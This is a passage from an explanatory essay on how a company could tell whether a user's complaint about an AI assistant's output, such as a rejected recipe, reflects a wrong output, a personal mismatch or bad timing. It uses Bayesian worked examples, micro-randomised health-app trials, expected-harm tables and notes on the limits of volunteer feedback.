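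A user rejects a lasagne recipe. Another user then approves of it, and the first user rejects it again a few days later. To update the probability of each fault, the company multiplies the fault's starting probability by the probability of each new reaction if that fault is the cause, then divides the result by the sum of the products for all three faults, 0.314.

| Fault | Starting probability | Another user approves | First user disapproves again | Product | New probability |
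|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.080 | 25% |
| Personally unsuitable | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.216 | 69% |
| Ill-timed | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.018 | 6% |

The other combinations of reactions point to different faults.

| Another user | First user, later | Wrong | Personally unsuitable | Ill-timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproves | Disapproves | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Disapproves | Approves | 77% | 6% | 17% |
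| Approves | Approves | 8% | 23% | 69% |

The other user's reaction mainly separates wrong outputs from the rest, and the first user's second reaction mainly identifies ill-timed ones. More reactions would help distinguish the faults. For example, if another person also approves of the recipe that the first user rejected twice, the probability that it is wrong falls from 25% to 7%, and the probability that it is personally unsuitable rises to 86%.

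The figure of 0.8 allows for slips, and it roughly fits the repeat test after three days, in which about one judgement in five may have been a slip. Other assumptions can give a very different answer. Suppose few people would notice the error, as with the unsafe processing time for canned beans, and only 15% of other users would disapprove. One user's approval is then weak evidence that the recipe is right, and the same reactions leave a 59% chance that it is wrong.

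The second reaction also has to come from a different kind of moment. If the user sees the lasagne recipe again in another meeting, she will probably dismiss it again even if she would love it in the evening. If the probability of that is 0.8, the chance that the recipe is ill-timed is 33% after the second dismissal, compared with 6% if she dismisses it at a different kind of moment.

The calculation also doesn't account for outputs that are correct but unwelcome. If enough people objected to the warning about the overnight lasagne, the calculation would, with high confidence, classify the warning as wrong, so the company still needs the separate check of the facts.

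### Varying the moment at random

Further reactions can mislead if something else changes between them. A user may accept a recipe in the evening because the assistant offers its best recipes then, rather than because the evening suits the user better. An experiment avoids this by offering the same recipe at randomly chosen times.

Health researchers use a suitable design, the micro-randomised trial, to test messages that encourage people to exercise or eat well. It works as follows:

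1. The researchers choose decision points, such as five times a day when an app could send a message.
2. At each point, the app checks whether the person is available, for example not driving.
3. If so, it randomly sends the message or stays silent, with known probabilities.
4. The researchers measure what the person does soon afterwards, such as how many steps they take in the next half hour.
5. They compare the results with and without a message, first overall and then by time, place or other circumstances.

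Each person goes through both conditions many times, so lasting differences between people can't easily explain the result. Designers can then turn the comparisons by circumstance into timing rules. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions (2020)* gives the example of HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks. If its suggestions work only when people are at home or at work, the next version should send them only there.

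*To Prompt or Not to Prompt?* (Bidargaddi, Almirall and colleagues, 2018) reports such a trial with 1,255 users of a workplace well-being app over 89 days. Each day, the app randomly chose one of six times from 8.30 a.m. to 8.30 p.m. and then sent a health message with a probability of 50%. Users were 3.9% more likely to record their habits and feelings in the next 24 hours if they got a message. The increase was 8.7% at weekends and 2.5% on weekdays, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

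The trial couldn't establish a difference between weekends and weekdays, even with more than a thousand people over three months. It also didn't hold the content completely fixed, because the app matched its messages to the user's recent entries, the time and the weather. A cleaner test of timing would send the same messages at every time tested.

The same design can keep the time of a message fixed and vary its content. *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of this kind with 350 users of Drink Less, an app for cutting down on alcohol. At eight each evening for 30 days, the app sent its standard reminder, a newly written message or nothing. A message made people 3.5 times as likely to open the app in the next hour, and the old and new wording worked about equally well. If users had complained about the old reminder,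 this result would have been a reason to suspect something other than its wording.

The choice of what to measure matters just as much. Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, randomised messages to 287 people with high blood pressure at 187,517 decision points. The messages didn't increase walking in the next hour or choices of low-salt food in the next day, although messages about diet nearly doubled app use in the next hour. A company that timed its messages by app use could interrupt people when they tend to pick up their phones, without helping them.

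Researchers can also randomise the rule that decides when to help. In *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, Elmer, Wolf and colleagues (2025) sent six surveys a day to 25 people seeking psychotherapy. For each survey, they randomised which of four rules decided whether an app would encourage the person to contact someone they knew. The first rule required a high distress score, the second a score that was unusually high for that person, and the third a statement from the person that talking to someone would help. Under the fourth, the app sent nothing.

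Participants rated the timing and helpfulness of the prompts separately, and both ratings were higher when they had said they needed support. Prompting people on that basis also produced fewer prompts. Asking about a need beforehand therefore worked better than inferring it from distress, at least in this small group. However, few people would answer six surveys a day to improve routine recommendations, such as what to have for dinner.

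An assistant could run a similar experiment by offering the same recipe to several users, sometimes during meetings and sometimes in the evening. Each fault would produce a different pattern of acceptance, shown here with invented rates.

| Fault | This user, meeting | This user, evening | Others, meeting | Others, evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and users notice | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
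| Personally unsuitable | 10% | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Ill-timed for this user only | 10% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Ill-timed for everyone | 10% | 60% | 10% | 60% |

Differences this large would start to show after ten or so offers at each time. Telling a 50% acceptance rate from a 55% one would take about 1,600 offers at each time, by the usual statistical standards. No single user will get that many dinner suggestions, so a company can learn small timing effects only for groups of users. It shouldn't randomise timing where an ill-timed offer could be dangerous, such as while the user is driving.

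### Deciding where to send a complaint

Once the company has some evidence of which kind of fault the complaint reports, it can use the complaint to correct the shared model (or the source the model relies on), the user's profile or a timing rule. If the output has several faults, it can correct more than one of these. If the evidence is too weak, the company can store the complaint with a record of the output and the circumstances, and wait for more.

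The most likely fault isn't always the one to act on first, because some mistakes affect far more people than others. Suppose 1,000 people will ask next month for the recipe that the first user rejected twice and another user liked, and 900 of them eat beef. Suppose also that the assistant will make ten more dinner suggestions to the user who complained. The table counts the people or suggestions that each response to the complaint would fail.

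| Response | If the recipe is wrong | If it is personally unsuitable | If it is ill-timed | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw it for everyone | 0 | 900 | 900 | 671 |
| Stop offering this user beef | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 255 |
| Stop suggestions during her meetings | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 262 |

The last column weights each outcome by the unrounded probabilities (about 25%, 69% and 6%). Changing the user's profile is the best of the three responses, but nearly all of its expected failures come from the 25% chance that the recipe is wrong. The company should therefore check the recipe first, even though the fault is probably personal. A perfect check followed by the right response would reduce the expected failures to about one. A check that misses 30% of errors would still leave about 76, plus any caused by wrongly flagging a good recipe.

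Choosing wrongly between the profile and the timing rule would spoil at most ten suggestions in this example, so the company can try one and check the result. It could leave out beef for two weeks, then offer it once on a free evening. This change is easy to reverse, whereas OpenAI had to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o to undo a bad update.

These considerations suggest an order for handling complaints:

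1. If the complaint might concern a fact or safety, check the output. A language-model filter for complaints that apply to everyone can help to find these cases. While the check is under way, the company can suspend an output that might be dangerous, such as the canning recipe.
2. If the output is wrong, correct it for everyone. If it is correct but unwelcome, leave the content alone and consider only whether the tone could be better.
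3. If the user has chosen a scope or given a reason, apply the change that far and no further.
4. Otherwise, make a small, temporary change for this user and collect reactions at other moments and from other people. Extend the change only if those reactions support it.

The seriousness of misclassifying a complaint also depends on how much harm each failure does. If the company mistakes a complaint about peanuts for one about timing, it fails only one person, but she may be allergic. The company should therefore treat the complaint as a possible health need even on weak evidence.

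### What the feedback can't settle

Users don't complain about most outputs, and few outputs get the repeated reactions the Bayesian calculation needs. In De Toni and colleagues' data, about 29% of Kuaishou users gave any negative feedback in a month. Among those the researchers analysed, 60% flagged fewer than one in 1,000 videos they saw. Only 2.6% of the videos people watched were ones they had seen before.

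Even those repeats can mislead. About 8% of the users flagged a video on a later viewing after letting it pass the first time. In at least three-quarters of these cases, the first viewing lasted no time at all, so the user had probably swiped past without forming an opinion. Those later flags are therefore weak evidence of a change of mind or an effect of timing.

People give more feedback when it takes less effort. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that volunteers with the one-click button gave about twice as much feedback as those without it. After Mozilla excluded the heaviest users, the rates were 50 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos with the button and 23 without. But more clicks from people who already complain would still reveal little about everyone else.

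If people choose whether to answer, even a huge number of answers may leave the causes of complaints almost unknown. In the earlier example, 14% of the users who complained gave a reason, and 7% of those blamed the timing, which is 1% of all complaints. The other 86% gave no reason, so without further assumptions the share of complaints caused by ill-timed outputs could be anywhere from 1% to 87%. Doubling the number of users would not narrow that range.

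Experiments avoid this problem only for the moments they test. The well-being app never sent messages on weekend mornings, so its trial can't show whether those would have been good times. Trials also measure average effects. A trial may show that people generally dislike getting recipes during meetings, even though a particular user dismissed one because it contained beef.

A small random sample of complaints can be more useful than feedback from many volunteers. If a company picked 200 complaints at random and learned the reason for every one through a short interview, it could estimate a 20% share of ill-timed outputs to within about six percentage points. It could use the results to set the Bayesian calculation's starting probabilities, which volunteer feedback can't reliably supply. Paying people to be interviewed would help, because each person who declines makes the estimate less certain.
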